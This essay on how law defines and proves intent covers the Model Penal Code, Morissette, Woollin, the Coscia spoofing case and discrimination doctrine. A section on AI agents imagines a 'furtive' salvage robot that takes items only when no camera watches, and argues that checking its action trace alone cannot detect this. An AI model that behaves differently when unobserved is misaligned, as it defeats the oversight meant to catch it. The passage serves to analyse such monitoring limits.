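# How the law defines and proves intent, and whether its methods could serve for AI agents

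## What a mental-state requirement is

Criminal law and much of civil law make people's liability depend partly on their state of mind: what they were trying to do, what they knew, and which dangers they noticed and ignored. Lawyers call the mental state that a crime requires *mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind". The outward part, the *actus reus*, is the conduct, circumstances and results that the law forbids. Most serious crimes require both. Courts have applied these ideas for centuries without being able to observe a defendant's mind directly, which is one reason to ask whether similar rules could govern AI agents, programs that choose and carry out actions with little human direction.

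A case about scrap metal shows how much can depend on the mental half of a crime. In December 1948 a Michigan scrap collector named Morissette was hunting deer on a US Air Force practice bombing range when he came across heaps of spent practice-bomb casings, some of which had been rusting there for four years or more. He loaded three tons of them onto his truck in broad daylight, flattened them and sold them for $84. When investigators came, he told them what he had done and said he had thought nobody wanted the casings. Prosecutors charged him under a federal statute against stealing or "knowingly converting" government property. Converting property means treating it as one's own.

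The trial judge refused to let Morissette's lawyer argue to the jury that his client had acted innocently. In the judge's view, it was enough that Morissette had meant to take the casings and had no permission, because the taking itself raised a presumption of guilty intent. The jury convicted. A divided Sixth Circuit upheld the conviction in *Morissette v. United States* (1951), observing that he had never asked anyone at the air base for permission to take the casings. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in *Morissette v. United States* (1952). Justice Jackson could not see how anyone could knowingly convert property that he truly believed to be abandoned. Whether Morissette stole the three tons of casings therefore depended on whether he believed they had been abandoned.

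A person can also have the guilty mind without the guilty act. If a man takes junk that its owner has abandoned, believing that he is stealing it, he has not committed theft, though a prosecutor might charge him with attempted theft.

Whether to believe Morissette was a decision for the fact-finder, the jury or judge who decides what happened and what the defendant's mental state was. The U.S. Supreme Court did not declare him innocent, but held that the trial judge was wrong to take that decision away from the jury. Jackson wrote that jurors might have disbelieved Morissette, since he knew he was on government land, asked nobody for permission, and had a reason to lie, or might have believed him because he took the property openly and was candid about it afterwards.

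In a criminal case the prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, while in a civil case the claimant generally needs to show only that a fact is more likely than not. American courts call the civil standard the preponderance of the evidence, and English courts call it the balance of probabilities. English judges now tell criminal jurors that they must be "sure" of guilt. The *Crown Court Compendium Part I* (2024), the Judiciary of England and Wales' handbook for directing juries, shows that both standards can apply in one trial. The prosecution must make the jury sure of guilt, but a defendant who denies committing a crime of which he was previously convicted has to prove only on the balance of probabilities that he did not commit it. The same evidence about a person's thoughts can therefore be strong enough to make him liable for damages but too weak to convict him.

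### Four grades of fault

By Morissette's time American courts had built up a confusing stock of phrases for the guilty mind, such as "malice aforethought" and "felonious intent". They also sorted crimes into "general intent" and "specific intent", labels that critics have long attacked as vague, as *Default Culpability Requirements* (2020) recounts. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and scholars, tried to clear this up in 1962 with the *Model Penal Code*, a draft criminal statute for legislatures to adopt. Section 2.02 replaces the old vocabulary with four words: purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. According to *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022), the Code has influenced American criminal law most through these provisions. Some states have enacted them almost unchanged. Under the New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements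 of Culpability*, for instance, a person is guilty of a murder, a felony or a misdemeanour only if they acted in one of these four ways.

The Code first breaks an offence into elements. An element may be conduct (firing a gun), a surrounding circumstance (the goods belong to somebody else) or a result (a death). The definitions vary a little with the kind of element. For a result they come to this:

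| Grade | Aim | Belief | Probability | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the actor's "conscious object" | No particular estimate necessary | Any | No part of the definition |
| Knowledge | None necessary | The actor is aware of what will happen | Practically certain | No part of the definition |
| Recklessness | None necessary | The actor is aware of the risk and disregards it | Substantial | The risk is unjustifiable, and running it departs grossly from what a law-abiding person would do |
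| Negligence | None necessary | The actor is unaware, but should be aware | Substantial | The risk is unjustifiable, and missing it departs grossly from a reasonable person's care |

An actor causes a result purposely if he aims to cause it, however unlikely he thinks it is. A poor marksman who fires at an enemy from half a mile away, fully expecting to miss, kills purposely if the bullet happens to hit. Whatever his aim, an actor causes a result knowingly if he is aware that it is practically certain, even if he regrets it or hopes it will not happen.

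Recklessness combines a fact about the defendant's mind with a value judgement. A surgeon who attempts a dangerous operation on a dying patient is aware of a substantial risk of death, but she is not reckless, because the risk is worth taking. The fact-finder must therefore decide whether the defendant noticed the risk, and then whether a law-abiding person would have taken it. Negligence also counts as a culpable state of mind, but it consists of not having a thought the actor should have had. Lawyers call this standard objective because it compares the actor's conduct with what a reasonable person would do, whatever the actor was thinking.

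A higher grade always satisfies a requirement for a lower one, so a statute against reckless killing also covers a killing on purpose. The required grade can differ from element to element. An arson statute might require the prosecutor to prove that the defendant purposely set fire to a building, knew that it belonged to someone else, and recklessly disregarded the risk that someone was inside. If a statute names a single grade without tying it to an element, that grade applies to all of them unless the legislature plainly intended otherwise. If it names none, the prosecutor must prove at least recklessness.

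This approach, which *§ 12.04 Model Penal Code* calls elemental, also determines when a mistake is a defence. A mistake of fact is a defence only when it rules out the grade that some element requires. Morissette took the casings purposely but, if he was telling the truth, did not know that they still had an owner who wanted them. If Congress had required only negligence about ownership, he might well have been guilty, since a reasonable hunter could be expected to wonder whether the Air Force had finished with casings on its own range. A mistake about the law itself rarely helps. If Morissette had known that the government wanted its casings but had thought that taking them was legal, section 2.02 would have given him no defence.

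Strict liability removes the mental-state requirement from an offence entirely, or from only one of its elements. In 1864 a Massachusetts court held that prosecutors could convict a seller of adulterated milk without showing that he knew of the adulteration. Jackson's opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court traces the growth of such "public welfare offenses" through liquor, tenement, narcotics and labour law. Factories, traffic and mass distribution had created new ways to hurt many strangers through mere inattention. The penalties were usually small, and the person in charge could usually prevent the violation with reasonable care.

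Legislatures and courts have also sometimes dropped a mental-state requirement because it was too hard to enforce. In an 1846 English case over adulterated tobacco, Baron Parke defended strict liability on the ground that officers would very seldom be able to prove knowledge. Strict liability allows a blameless person to be convicted, and judges have been uneasy about how far to take it. Judge Cardozo upheld moderate fines under a New York labour law but expressly left open whether a state could imprison people on the same terms. The *Model Penal Code* limits strict liability mostly to minor "violations" and to offences in other statutes where the legislature plainly meant to impose it.

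### Foresight that counts as intent

In ordinary speech, a person intends what he is trying to achieve. Lawyers often use the word more widely, to include results the actor foresaw but did not want. The leading American civil case on this wider meaning concerns a child and a garden chair.

On 16 July 1951, Brian Dailey, aged five years and nine months, was in a back yard with Ruth Garratt and her sister, both adults. Garratt went to sit where a light canvas chair had been, fell, and broke her hip. Her sister testified that Brian had pulled the chair away on purpose. The trial judge instead accepted Brian's account that he had moved the chair a few feet to sit in it himself, noticed Garratt lowering herself, and tried too late to push it back under her. The judge found, on the preponderance of the evidence, that Brian had not meant to hurt her or play a prank, and dismissed her claim for battery,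 the civil wrong of intentionally making harmful contact with another person.

In *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), the Supreme Court of Washington sent the case back to the trial judge. It held that a person intends a battery if he wants the contact or knows that it is "substantially certain" to follow, a rule it took from the *Restatement of Torts*, the American Law Institute's digest of the case law. The trial judge had found that Brian did not want the contact but had made no clear finding about what he knew. If Brian knew with substantial certainty that Garratt would try to sit where the chair had been, he was liable for her $11,000 in damages, whether or not he meant it as a prank. His age mattered only as evidence of what a five-year-old could be expected to know. When the case returned, the trial judge found that Brian did know, and Garratt won.

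Under this definition, awareness of a risk, even a very grave one, is not enough for intent. In *Spivey v. Battaglia*, a 1972 Florida case, a man gave a shy colleague an unwanted hug that left one side of her face paralysed. She needed the act to be unintentional because the time limit for suing over a battery had run out. The court agreed with her because no reasonable man in his position would have thought such a bizarre injury substantially certain. That reasoning is a little loose, because the test in *Garratt* depends on what the defendant himself knew, while the court applied the reasonable-man standard used for negligence. Courts easily move from one test to the other because what a reasonable person would have known is often the best evidence of what the defendant did know.

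Substantial certainty also needs some limit in space and time. A manufacturer who sells ten million ladders can be quite sure that somebody will fall off one, but the later *Restatement (Third) of Torts* was not meant to treat that kind of statistical knowledge as an intention to injure. The meaning of intention can also vary within one state. Washington law bars most employees from suing their employers over injuries at work unless the employer had a "deliberate intention" to injure. The Washington Supreme Court, which had also decided *Garratt*, confirmed in *Walston v. Boeing Co* (2014) that substantial certainty does not meet this requirement. The employer must have actually known that injury was certain and wilfully disregarded that knowledge.

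English judges reached a similar rule for murder after nearly forty years of trouble. They find what they call oblique intent where the defendant did not aim at a result but foresaw it as virtually certain. The difficulty was that murder in England requires an intention to kill or to cause really serious injury, and people kill in many ways without aiming at either. In *R v Hyam* (1975), a woman set fire to the house of her rival in love and killed the rival's children. The Law Lords upheld her murder conviction by three to two, but each judge in the majority gave a different test, requiring that she foresaw death or serious injury as highly probable, as probable, or as a serious risk. Later cases narrowed this but did little to clarify what trial judges should tell a jury.

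The House of Lords largely settled the line between intention and recklessness in *R v Woollin* (1998). Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing the boy's skull and killing him. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to do serious harm. The trial judge first told the jurors that they could not infer that Woollin intended serious harm unless they were sure that it was a virtual certainty and that he had realised this. The next morning, he told them it would be enough if Woollin had realised there was a "substantial risk" of it. They convicted him of murder. The Law Lords substituted manslaughter because the second direction had blurred intention into recklessness, and that distinction separates murder from manslaughter.

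Lord Steyn, who gave the main speech, admitted that under his test some very bad people would be guilty of manslaughter rather than murder. For example, a terrorist who plants a bomb may not foresee as virtually certain that it will kill the officer who comes to defuse it. He thought this tolerable, since manslaughter can carry a life sentence. He also left it unclear whether foresight is intention or only evidence of it. He said that a result foreseen as virtually certain *is* an intended result, yet the direction he approved tells jurors only when they are *not* entitled to find intention, which seems to leave them free not to find it even when the defendant had that foresight. *Woollin: more on foresight and all that*, a commentary on the case, says that the earlier authorities had seemed to make foresight only evidence of intention, except where the defendant saw the result as inevitable.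 In 2003 the Court of Appeal still said that Lord Lane, who devised the direction, had thought of it as a rule of evidence. The two readings seldom lead to different verdicts in practice, but anyone who wants to write down an exact definition of intention has to choose between them.

Lord Steyn also warned that "intent" need not mean the same thing throughout the criminal law, and the law of murder may change. *Law of homicide* (2026), a consultation by the Law Commission, the official law-reform body for England and Wales, proposes splitting murder by what the killer intended. First-degree murder would require an intention to kill, and second-degree murder would include killings where the killer intended only serious injury. The consultation closed on 30 September, and the legal journalist Rozenberg reports in *Murder, she wrote* that final recommendations should come in 2028.

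### The same bomb under each grade

An old classroom example shows how the definitions differ. The owner of some cargo insures it for far more than it is worth and hides a time bomb in one of the crates. The crate goes onto a passenger aircraft, the bomb explodes in flight, and everyone aboard dies. The example keeps these facts fixed and changes only the owner's mental state.

He always wants the cargo destroyed, since that is how he gets paid, so he destroys it purposely. Suppose he knows that the bomb will go off at altitude and puts the chance of any one of the passengers surviving at one in ten thousand. He has nothing against them and would be glad to hear of survivors. Under the *Model Penal Code* he kills them knowingly. An English jury could find that he intended their deaths, and in a civil suit a court following *Garratt* would hold that he did.

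Now suppose that he meant the bomb to explode in an empty hold two hours after landing. He knew the flight often ran late, put the chance of passengers still being aboard at one in ten, and went ahead. He was reckless, because he was aware of a substantial risk that an insurance fraud cannot justify. He would still be reckless if he had put the chance at six in ten, or even nine in ten, because nine in ten is not practical certainty. The Code's separate provisions on homicide can treat extremely callous recklessness as murder, so the grade of mental state does not always determine the name of the crime. In English law, an estimate of nine in ten would have been enough for the intent needed for murder according to at least one of the majority in *Hyam*, but it would not be enough under *Woollin*.

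If he never considered that there might be a delay, he was at most negligent, and only if a reasonable person would have considered it. If the freight agent had assured him that the crate would spend the night alone in a locked shed, and then put it on an earlier flight without telling him, he might have no culpable state of mind about the passengers at all, though a jury may still find him negligent for relying on anyone's assurance when planting a bomb.

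Changing the owner's estimate doesn't turn any of this into purpose, because his aim has to change. If the insurance is instead on the life of a business partner who is on board, the partner's death becomes the means to the money. The owner then kills him purposely, even if he bought a cheap bomb that he thought would probably fail.

The cheap bomb is also a problem in the cargo version. Suppose the owner knows that half of all such bombs never go off. Planting one is then not practically certain to kill anyone, so under the wording of section 2.02 he is only reckless towards the passengers. Yet he knows that they will all die if his plan works. A bad detonator hardly seems a reason to lower his guilt from knowledge to recklessness. A definition could avoid this result by basing knowledge on what he foresaw would happen if his plan succeeded.

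### Intention and motive

The insurance money is the cargo owner's motive, the further reason behind his intention to destroy the cargo. Lord Bridge illustrated the difference in *R v Moloney* (1985) with a man on the run who boards a plane that he knows is going to Manchester. The man intends to travel to Manchester, although it is the last place he wants to be, and his motive is to escape his pursuers. Morissette's motive was to cover the cost of his hunting trip. Because a thief on the same range might have had the same motive, the two men are distinguished by their beliefs about who owned the casings, not by their motives.

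Criminal law usually ignores motive when deciding guilt. A son who kills his suffering father out of pity intends the death as much as one who kills for the inheritance. One reason is that the rules protect the victim, who loses the same thing either way. This is even clearer in civil law, where a defendant may be liable for an intentional wrong even if he was seeking the plaintiff's own good, according to the Prosser and Keeton treatise that an Indiana court quoted in *Wallace v. Rosen* (2002). A second reason is that a general excuse for good motives would let everyone with a cause decide which laws applied to him. Motive is also hard to prove, because people act from several motives at once and are not always honest with themselves about which one moved them, whereas whether a man knew that the gun was loaded is at least a fairly definite question.

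Motive still matters in court. Judges weigh it in sentencing, and prosecutors use it as evidence of intent, since a person with a reason to want someone dead is more likely to have killed them deliberately than by accident. The Judiciary of England and Wales notes that juries often hear evidence of a defendant's past misconduct because motive is in dispute.

The line between intent and motive also depends on how the legislature has defined the offence, because a motive is itself a further intention that the act serves. The cargo owner intends to plant the bomb in order to destroy the cargo, and to destroy the cargo in order to collect the insurance money. If the charge is destroying property, the wish for the money is only a motive, but if the charge is burning or blowing up goods with intent to defraud an insurer, that wish is an element the prosecutor must prove.

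Mens rea is therefore a partial precedent for rules about an actor's reasons. It shows that a legal system can routinely make the status of an act depend on what the actor aimed at or believed. But the fact-finder ordinarily asks only whether the defendant aimed at the forbidden result, foresaw it, or ignored the risk of it. The fact-finder does not ask why he wanted what he wanted, except under the smaller class of rules that forbid an act only when someone does it for a particular purpose.

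### Specification, trace and policy

Applying such a rule to an artificial agent requires some terms from computing. A *specification* is a statement of what the agent must and must not do, such as "never delete a customer's file", against which someone can train or check it. A *trace* is the ordered record of the states the agent passed through and the actions it took in one run. A *policy* is the rule, written by a programmer or learned in training, by which the agent chooses an action in every situation it might meet, including those it never does meet.

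Many specifications can be checked from the trace alone. The log shows, for example, whether the agent deleted a customer's file. A specification with a mental element requires more than the trace, as Morissette's casings suggest. Suppose two salvage robots work in a large yard. The first robot's policy is to collect any item that the yard's register lists as abandoned, and the second's is to collect any item that no camera is pointing at. On separate runs, each comes to a pile of casings that the register lists as abandoned and no camera covers, loads it and drives to the gate. The two traces contain the same states and actions in the same order.

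The robots are nonetheless doing different things. If the register had named an owner, the first robot would have left the pile alone and the second would have taken it. If there had been a camera, the first would have loaded the pile anyway and the second would have rolled past. None of this happened, so it appears in neither trace. Because the traces are equal, any test that takes a trace and returns "pass" or "fail", however strict or clever, must return the same result for both, so it cannot pass the honest robot and fail the furtive one. To treat them differently, an examiner has to look beyond that one trace, at the policy, the agent's inner workings, or its conduct in other situations where the two aims would lead to different actions.

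Morissette's trial judge in effect applied a test of this kind to a very short trace when he presumed the intent from the taking. The U.S. Supreme Court wanted the jury to consider a longer trace that included the daylight, the rusting heaps of casings and Morissette's frank talk with investigators. This is an improvement, since most thieves do not behave that way. But a thief who had planned ahead could have loaded his truck at noon and told the same story just as openly, and on that record alone a jury would have had to reach the same verdict for both men.

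## Rules that forbid an act only when it is done for a certain reason

Burglary is a simple example of a crime that depends on a further purpose. In England, someone who climbs through a stranger's window to get out of the rain is only a trespasser, which is normally a matter for the civil courts. If he climbs in meaning to steal, he is a burglar as soon as he is inside. The prosecutor has to prove that he entered as a trespasser meaning to steal, but not that he stole anything.

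The law of attempt also punishes people for a purpose they may never carry out. The defendant must have gone beyond mere preparation, for example by aiming a loaded rifle at his neighbour, but he need not have fired. Because the harm has not occurred, the law can require a more specific intention than it does for the completed crime. In England, an intention to cause really serious injury is enough for murder but not for attempted murder.

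Some rules forbid everyday acts, such as cancelling an order or turning down a job applicant, only when someone does them for a forbidden reason. They differ from rules against acts that are wrong whatever the reason, such as climbing through a stranger's window.

### Spoofing

A commodity exchange matches orders to buy, called bids, with orders to sell, called offers. Traders may cancel an order at any time before execution, when the trade takes place, and many cancel far more orders than they complete. In 2010 Congress made it a crime to spoof, which the statute defines as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before ...". In the exchange's records, a spoofed order can look exactly like an honest order that the trader later withdrew.

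Michael Coscia was the first person a jury convicted under this provision. The Seventh Circuit's decision in his appeal, *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), describes his method. He traded futures, which are contracts to buy or sell a commodity later at a price fixed now, through two programs he had commissioned. The programs placed a small order, sometimes for as few as five contracts, at the price Coscia wanted. They then placed much larger orders, often for fifty contracts or more, on the opposite side of the market.

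In one round of copper trading, Coscia's program offered five contracts at 32755 on the exchange's price scale, slightly above the market. It then placed large bids at 32740, 32745 and 32750. Other traders and their programs reacted to what looked like rising demand, and somebody bought the five contracts at 32755. The program next bid for five contracts at 32750 and offered 184 contracts, first at 32770 and then at 32765, so that copper seemed plentiful. It bought its five contracts back and cancelled the large offers. The round took about two-thirds of a second and gained the smallest possible price step on five contracts. Coscia's programs repeated it tens of thousands of times over about ten weeks in 2011 and made him $1.4 million.

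The large orders sometimes exposed Coscia to $50 million of risk, and it would have been ruinous if other traders had accepted many of them. The programs therefore cancelled them after a short time, usually some milliseconds, or when somebody had filled part of a large order or all of the small one. Jeremiah Park, who wrote the programs, testified that Coscia had asked for something "like a decoy" that would "pump" the market. Park took this to mean that Coscia wanted other traders' algorithms to react.

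The trading records fitted that account:

| Exchange | Small orders filled | Large orders filled |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 35.61% | 0.08% |
| Intercontinental Exchange | About 52% of 6,782 | 0.5% of 24,814 |

Only 0.57% of Coscia's large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65% of the large orders from other high-frequency traders. A compliance director at the Intercontinental Exchange testified that traders normally cancel large and small orders at the same rate. Of the traders his team looked at in that period, only Coscia cancelled large orders at a completely different rate from small ones.

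Coscia argued that all his orders were real because anyone quick enough could have traded on them. He had noticed that more trading happened when one side of the market was larger than the other, and built a program based on this. When investigators asked him why the program cancelled large orders that were about to be filled but not small ones, he said that was just how it was programmed. The jury convicted him, and the trial judge sentenced him to three years in prison.

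On appeal, Coscia's lawyers argued that the statute was unconstitutionally vague. They said that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders and that nothing tangible separated his intent from anyone else's. *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge*, a note by the law firm Davis Polk, reports that traders also feared the wording could cover many legitimate strategies.

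The Seventh Circuit rejected the argument on two grounds. It held that Coscia's conduct was so plainly what Congress had forbidden that he could not object to the law on behalf of hypothetical honest traders. It also held that the intent requirement made the statute narrower and clearer. Prosecutors can charge only people who they expect a jury will find intended to cancel an order when they placed it, so a high cancellation rate is not enough. The judges contrasted spoofing with a stop-loss order, which tells a broker to sell once the price reaches a certain level, and with a fill-or-kill order, which the exchange must either complete at once or cancel. Traders who use these orders want them to go through if the right conditions arise.

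This distinction needs care because Coscia's programs also cancelled orders under certain conditions. His lawyers said that the government was really separating an intent to fill orders in some circumstances from an intent to cancel them in some circumstances. The judges answered that he had always meant to cancel the large orders. A few of them did trade, so "always" can only describe his aim. The owner of a stop-loss order wants it to end in a sale at the chosen price, whereas Coscia did not want his large orders filled and had paid a programmer to prevent it.

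By the same reasoning, the court rejected his claim that an order cannot be fraudulent if anyone can accept it. In the court's view, he deceived others by placing orders that he did not want anyone to accept, which created a false impression of supply and demand. Quinn Emanuel's *The White Collar Appeal Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud*, another law firm's note, reports that the court took the same view in August 2025 when it ruled against three former JPMorgan traders.

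Prosecutors could not have proved much from one cancelled order. They relied on hundreds of thousands of orders and on the trading policy, which Coscia had described to Park in plain words and Park had written as code. Few defendants leave such good evidence, and a trading program that had learned for itself when to cancel orders might leave neither a plain description of its policy nor readable code.

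### "Because of" and "in spite of"

Employers in most of the United States may turn down an applicant for almost any reason. But Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids them to reject or dismiss someone "because of" race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection imposes a similar limit on governments. The Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that a law that does not mention race violates that guarantee only if it has a discriminatory purpose, though a judge may infer the purpose partly from the law's unequal effects.

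In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court had to decide whether knowing that a law will have an unequal effect amounts to a purpose to discriminate. Massachusetts ranked every veteran who passed a civil service examination above every non-veteran. In 1973 Helen Feeney got the third-highest mark on an examination but was ranked behind twelve male veterans, eleven of whom had scored lower. About 98% of the state's veterans were men, largely because the armed forces had long limited how many women could join.

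The legislators obviously knew this. Feeney relied on the old presumption that people intend the natural and foreseeable consequences of their actions, and a judge in the lower court had agreed that the harm to women was inevitable. She would have had an excellent case under the substantial-certainty standard of *Garratt v. Dailey*.

She lost by seven votes to two. Justice Stewart wrote that a discriminatory purpose means more than awareness of consequences. The legislature must have chosen the law at least partly "because of", and not merely "in spite of", its effect on women. In the terms of the *Model Penal Code*, the rule requires purpose, not just knowledge. Stewart accepted that an inevitable effect can support a strong inference that someone wanted it, but he thought the evidence in this case was against that inference. The preference began as help for Civil War veterans, women who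 had served could claim it, and it also disadvantaged many men. Justice Stevens, who agreed with Stewart, counted 1,867,000 such men and 2,954,000 women.

Justice Marshall, dissenting, replied that wanting to help one group does not rule out wanting to hold back another. Legislators act for several reasons, and judges can seldom tell which one dominated. When a foreseeable effect is this lopsided, he argued, the state should have to prove that sex played no part. He also noted that until 1971 the preference had not applied to jobs "especially calling for women", which in practice meant low-grade clerical and secretarial work. This exemption is better evidence than the numbers alone, because it suggests that legislators had thought about where women belonged in the civil service, but it does not prove that they passed the preference to keep women there.

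### When there are several reasons

Marshall's point about mixed reasons had already come up in a dispute over an Ohio schoolteacher named Doyle. He had quarrelled with a colleague, who slapped him, and argued with cafeteria staff over how much spaghetti they served him. He had sworn about pupils and made an obscene gesture at two girls. He had also called a radio station and told it about a new dress code for teachers, and the lower courts held that the Constitution protected the call as free speech. When the school board declined to renew his contract, its letter cited both the call and the gesture.

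The trial judge ordered the school board to take Doyle back because his phone call had played a "substantial part" in its decision. In *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977), the Supreme Court set that order aside and established a two-part test. Doyle first had to show that the protected call was a motivating factor in the decision. The board could then escape liability by showing, by a preponderance of the evidence, that it would have made the same decision without the call. Justice Rehnquist reasoned that a weak teacher should not be able to save his job by doing something dramatic and constitutionally protected just before the board reviews his record. The board won after the case returned to the lower courts.

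Under the *Mt. Healthy* test, a fact-finder must decide what the board would have done without the forbidden reason, using ordinary evidence such as Doyle's record and how the board treated other troublesome teachers. The board has the burden of proof, so it loses if the evidence doesn't settle the question. But officials who acted partly for a forbidden reason owe the victim nothing if they prove they would have done the same thing without it.

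In 1991, Congress set a different rule for employers. An employee can establish a violation of Title VII by showing that race, sex or another listed trait was a motivating factor, even if other factors also mattered. An employer that proves it would have made the same decision anyway avoids damages and need not give the employee the job, but it has still broken the law.

### Testing a stated reason

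An employer rarely admits to acting for a forbidden reason. It offers an acceptable one instead, and the employee has to show that this is a pretext, a false reason that hides the real one. American courts usually approach the problem in three steps set out by the Supreme Court in *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973).

Percy Green, a black mechanic and civil rights activist, lost his job at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas in a general layoff in 1964. He believed the company's reasons were racial. In protest, he and others stopped their cars across the roads to its plant at the morning shift change, and he pleaded guilty to obstructing traffic. When the company advertised for mechanics in July 1965, Green applied. It turned him down, citing this "stall-in" and a later protest in which someone had chained the door of a building with employees inside.

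1. The employee must make out a *prima facie* case, meaning enough evidence to require an answer. Green could do this by showing that he belonged to a racial minority, that he applied and was qualified for an open job, that the company rejected him, and that it went on looking for people with his qualifications. These facts remove two of the commonest innocent explanations, that there was no vacancy or that the applicant could not do the work.
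2. The employer must then produce evidence of a lawful reason. McDonnell Douglas pointed to the protests. It did not have to convince anyone at this step that they were its real reason. As the Supreme Court repeated in 1978, the employer need only "articulate" one.
3. The employee then gets a chance to prove that the stated reason is a pretext. The most useful evidence for Green would have been that the company had kept or rehired white workers who had done something equally serious. He could also use its earlier treatment of him, its reaction to his lawful protests, and statistics on its hiring of black workers.

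Justice Powell, writing for all nine justices, said that the company could refuse to rehire someone who had blocked its roads, but only if it treated people of every race the same way. A court can therefore investigate the company's reason by looking at how it treated white workers whose cases were the same in every important way except race. Such workers may not exist, since few white mechanics had organised a stall-in. At the new trial, Green failed to prove that the company's stated reason was a pretext, and he lost.

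*McDonnell Douglas* left open what happens if the employee shows that the employer's stated reason is false. Melvin Hicks, a black shift commander at a halfway house in Missouri, had a satisfactory record until new managers arrived in 1984. Within months they had suspended, reprimanded, demoted and dismissed him. The trial judge did not believe their reasons. They had disciplined no other supervisor for violations by subordinates, they had overlooked worse conduct by Hicks's colleagues, and his immediate superior had provoked the quarrel that led to his dismissal. Yet the judge ruled against Hicks, because he had proved that there was a "crusade" to get rid of him but not that it was racial rather than personal.

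In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the judge was entitled to reach that result. Justice Scalia wrote that Title VII forbids discrimination but does not punish employers for giving unconvincing explanations. He imagined a company that already employs far more members of a minority than the local labour market would suggest. A hiring officer from that minority rejects an applicant from the same group, and the company dismisses the officer before the trial. If disbelieving the employer's explanation required a verdict for the applicant, the company could lose merely because the jury did not believe its account of the officer's reasons. The dissenters protested that employees would now have to disprove every innocent motive that a judge might find in the record. The halfway house, for example, had never claimed that its managers merely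 disliked Hicks.

The U.S. Supreme Court made discrimination somewhat easier to prove in *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000). A manufacturer had dismissed Roger Reeves, aged 57, supposedly for keeping poor attendance records. Reeves produced evidence that his records were accurate, and that a manager involved in the dismissal had told him he was too old for the job. The jury found for him under the federal law against age discrimination, but an appeal court threw out the verdict, saying that he needed more proof that age was the real reason. The justices unanimously reinstated it. They held that a *prima facie* case, together with good evidence that the employer's explanation is false, will usually be enough for a jury to find discrimination. It may not be enough if, for instance, the record clearly shows a different, lawful reason.

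Under *Hicks* and *Reeves*, a fact-finder who concludes that an employer gave a false reason for its decision may find discrimination but does not have to. That seems about right as a matter of evidence. People who discriminate have a strong motive to lie about it, so a lie makes discrimination more likely. But managers also lie to hide reasons that are merely petty or embarrassing, so the fact-finder still has to decide which kind of reason the lie was hiding.

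The Supreme Court last considered the procedure in *Ames v. Ohio Dept. of Youth Services* (2025) and left it in place, though two justices criticized it. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said that an Ohio agency had passed her over for a lesbian colleague, then demoted her and given her old post to a gay man. Several appeal courts required plaintiffs from majority groups to also show, at the first step, "background circumstances" suggesting that their employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority. The Court unanimously struck down this requirement because Title VII protects "any individual" in the same terms.

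In a footnote in *Ames*, the Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that judges may use the three steps at summary judgment, when a judge can end a case without a trial because no important fact is genuinely in dispute. The steps now matter most at this stage. Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, wrote separately that he seriously doubted judges may use them there. An employee at that stage should only have to show that there is something for a jury to decide, but the traditional wording of the third step requires her to prove pretext. The wording also fits badly with the 1991 rule on motivating factors, under which an employee can win even if the employer's stated reason was partly true. Lower courts still use the three steps, but the two justices have invited a case that would let them reconsider the procedure.

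Government agencies face a different rule about false reasons. In 2018 Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the next census would ask about citizenship, saying the Justice Department wanted the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal documents showed that Ross had wanted the question since soon after taking office, and that his staff had gone from agency to agency looking for one that would request it. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Chief Justice Roberts held that the evidence before Ross could reasonably have supported the question. The U.S. Supreme Court still sent the decision back to Ross, by five votes to four, because the official reason seemed to have been "contrived".

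Roberts did not say what the real reason was. He did not need to, because administrative law requires an agency to give a genuine reason, and giving a false one was itself the defect. Hicks had to prove one particular forbidden reason, so showing that his employer's explanation was false helped his case but did not settle it. The administrative rule is easier to apply than Title VII, but it is also easier to satisfy on a second attempt, since an agency with enough time can build a better record for the same choice. The administration ran out of time and dropped the question from the 2020 census.

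### Punishing thoughts

Critics object that such rules punish people for what they think. Two traders can send the same order, or two managers the same rejection letter, and only one of the two may have broken the law. The usual reply is that thought alone is never enough. Coscia could have thought about placing decoy orders for years without committing a crime, and an employer may hold any opinion about race so long as it does not act on it. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted a version of this reply in *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993). Mitchell had urged a group of young black men to attack a white boy because of his race, and state law allowed a longer sentence because they had chosen the victim for that reason. The justices unanimously upheld the sentence, observing that motive plays the same role in discrimination law.

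This reply shows that conduct is necessary, but it does not fully answer the objection, because the two traders still differ only in their reasons. A better answer is that the reason often changes the act's effects or likely consequences. An order that the trader hopes never to complete gives other traders false information about demand, and a burglar who enters a house to steal will probably do so if nobody stops him. For discrimination, the justification rests more on the wrong done to the rejected applicant. She loses the same job whatever the reason, but the law also protects her from losing it because of her race.

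The complaint that such rules are unworkable is harder to dismiss. Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools rather than let black and white residents swim together. In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to treat the council's motives as grounds for striking down the closure. Justice Black thought that the motive of a group of legislators was extremely difficult to identify, and that striking down a measure for its motive was futile because the council could pass it again and give better reasons. His view did not prevail, and later decisions such as *Davis* and *Feeney* do look for a discriminatory purpose. But his second point still applies to anyone who can repeat a decision and knows which reasons to leave off the record.

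### Looking only at effects

The law can avoid this difficulty by not requiring proof of a reason. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, an employer can break the law by using a neutral requirement that excludes far more people of one group than of another, whatever its reason for doing so. The doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which a North Carolina power company required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded black workers at a much higher rate, and the company could not show that they were related to job performance. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this was unlawful even if the company meant no harm.

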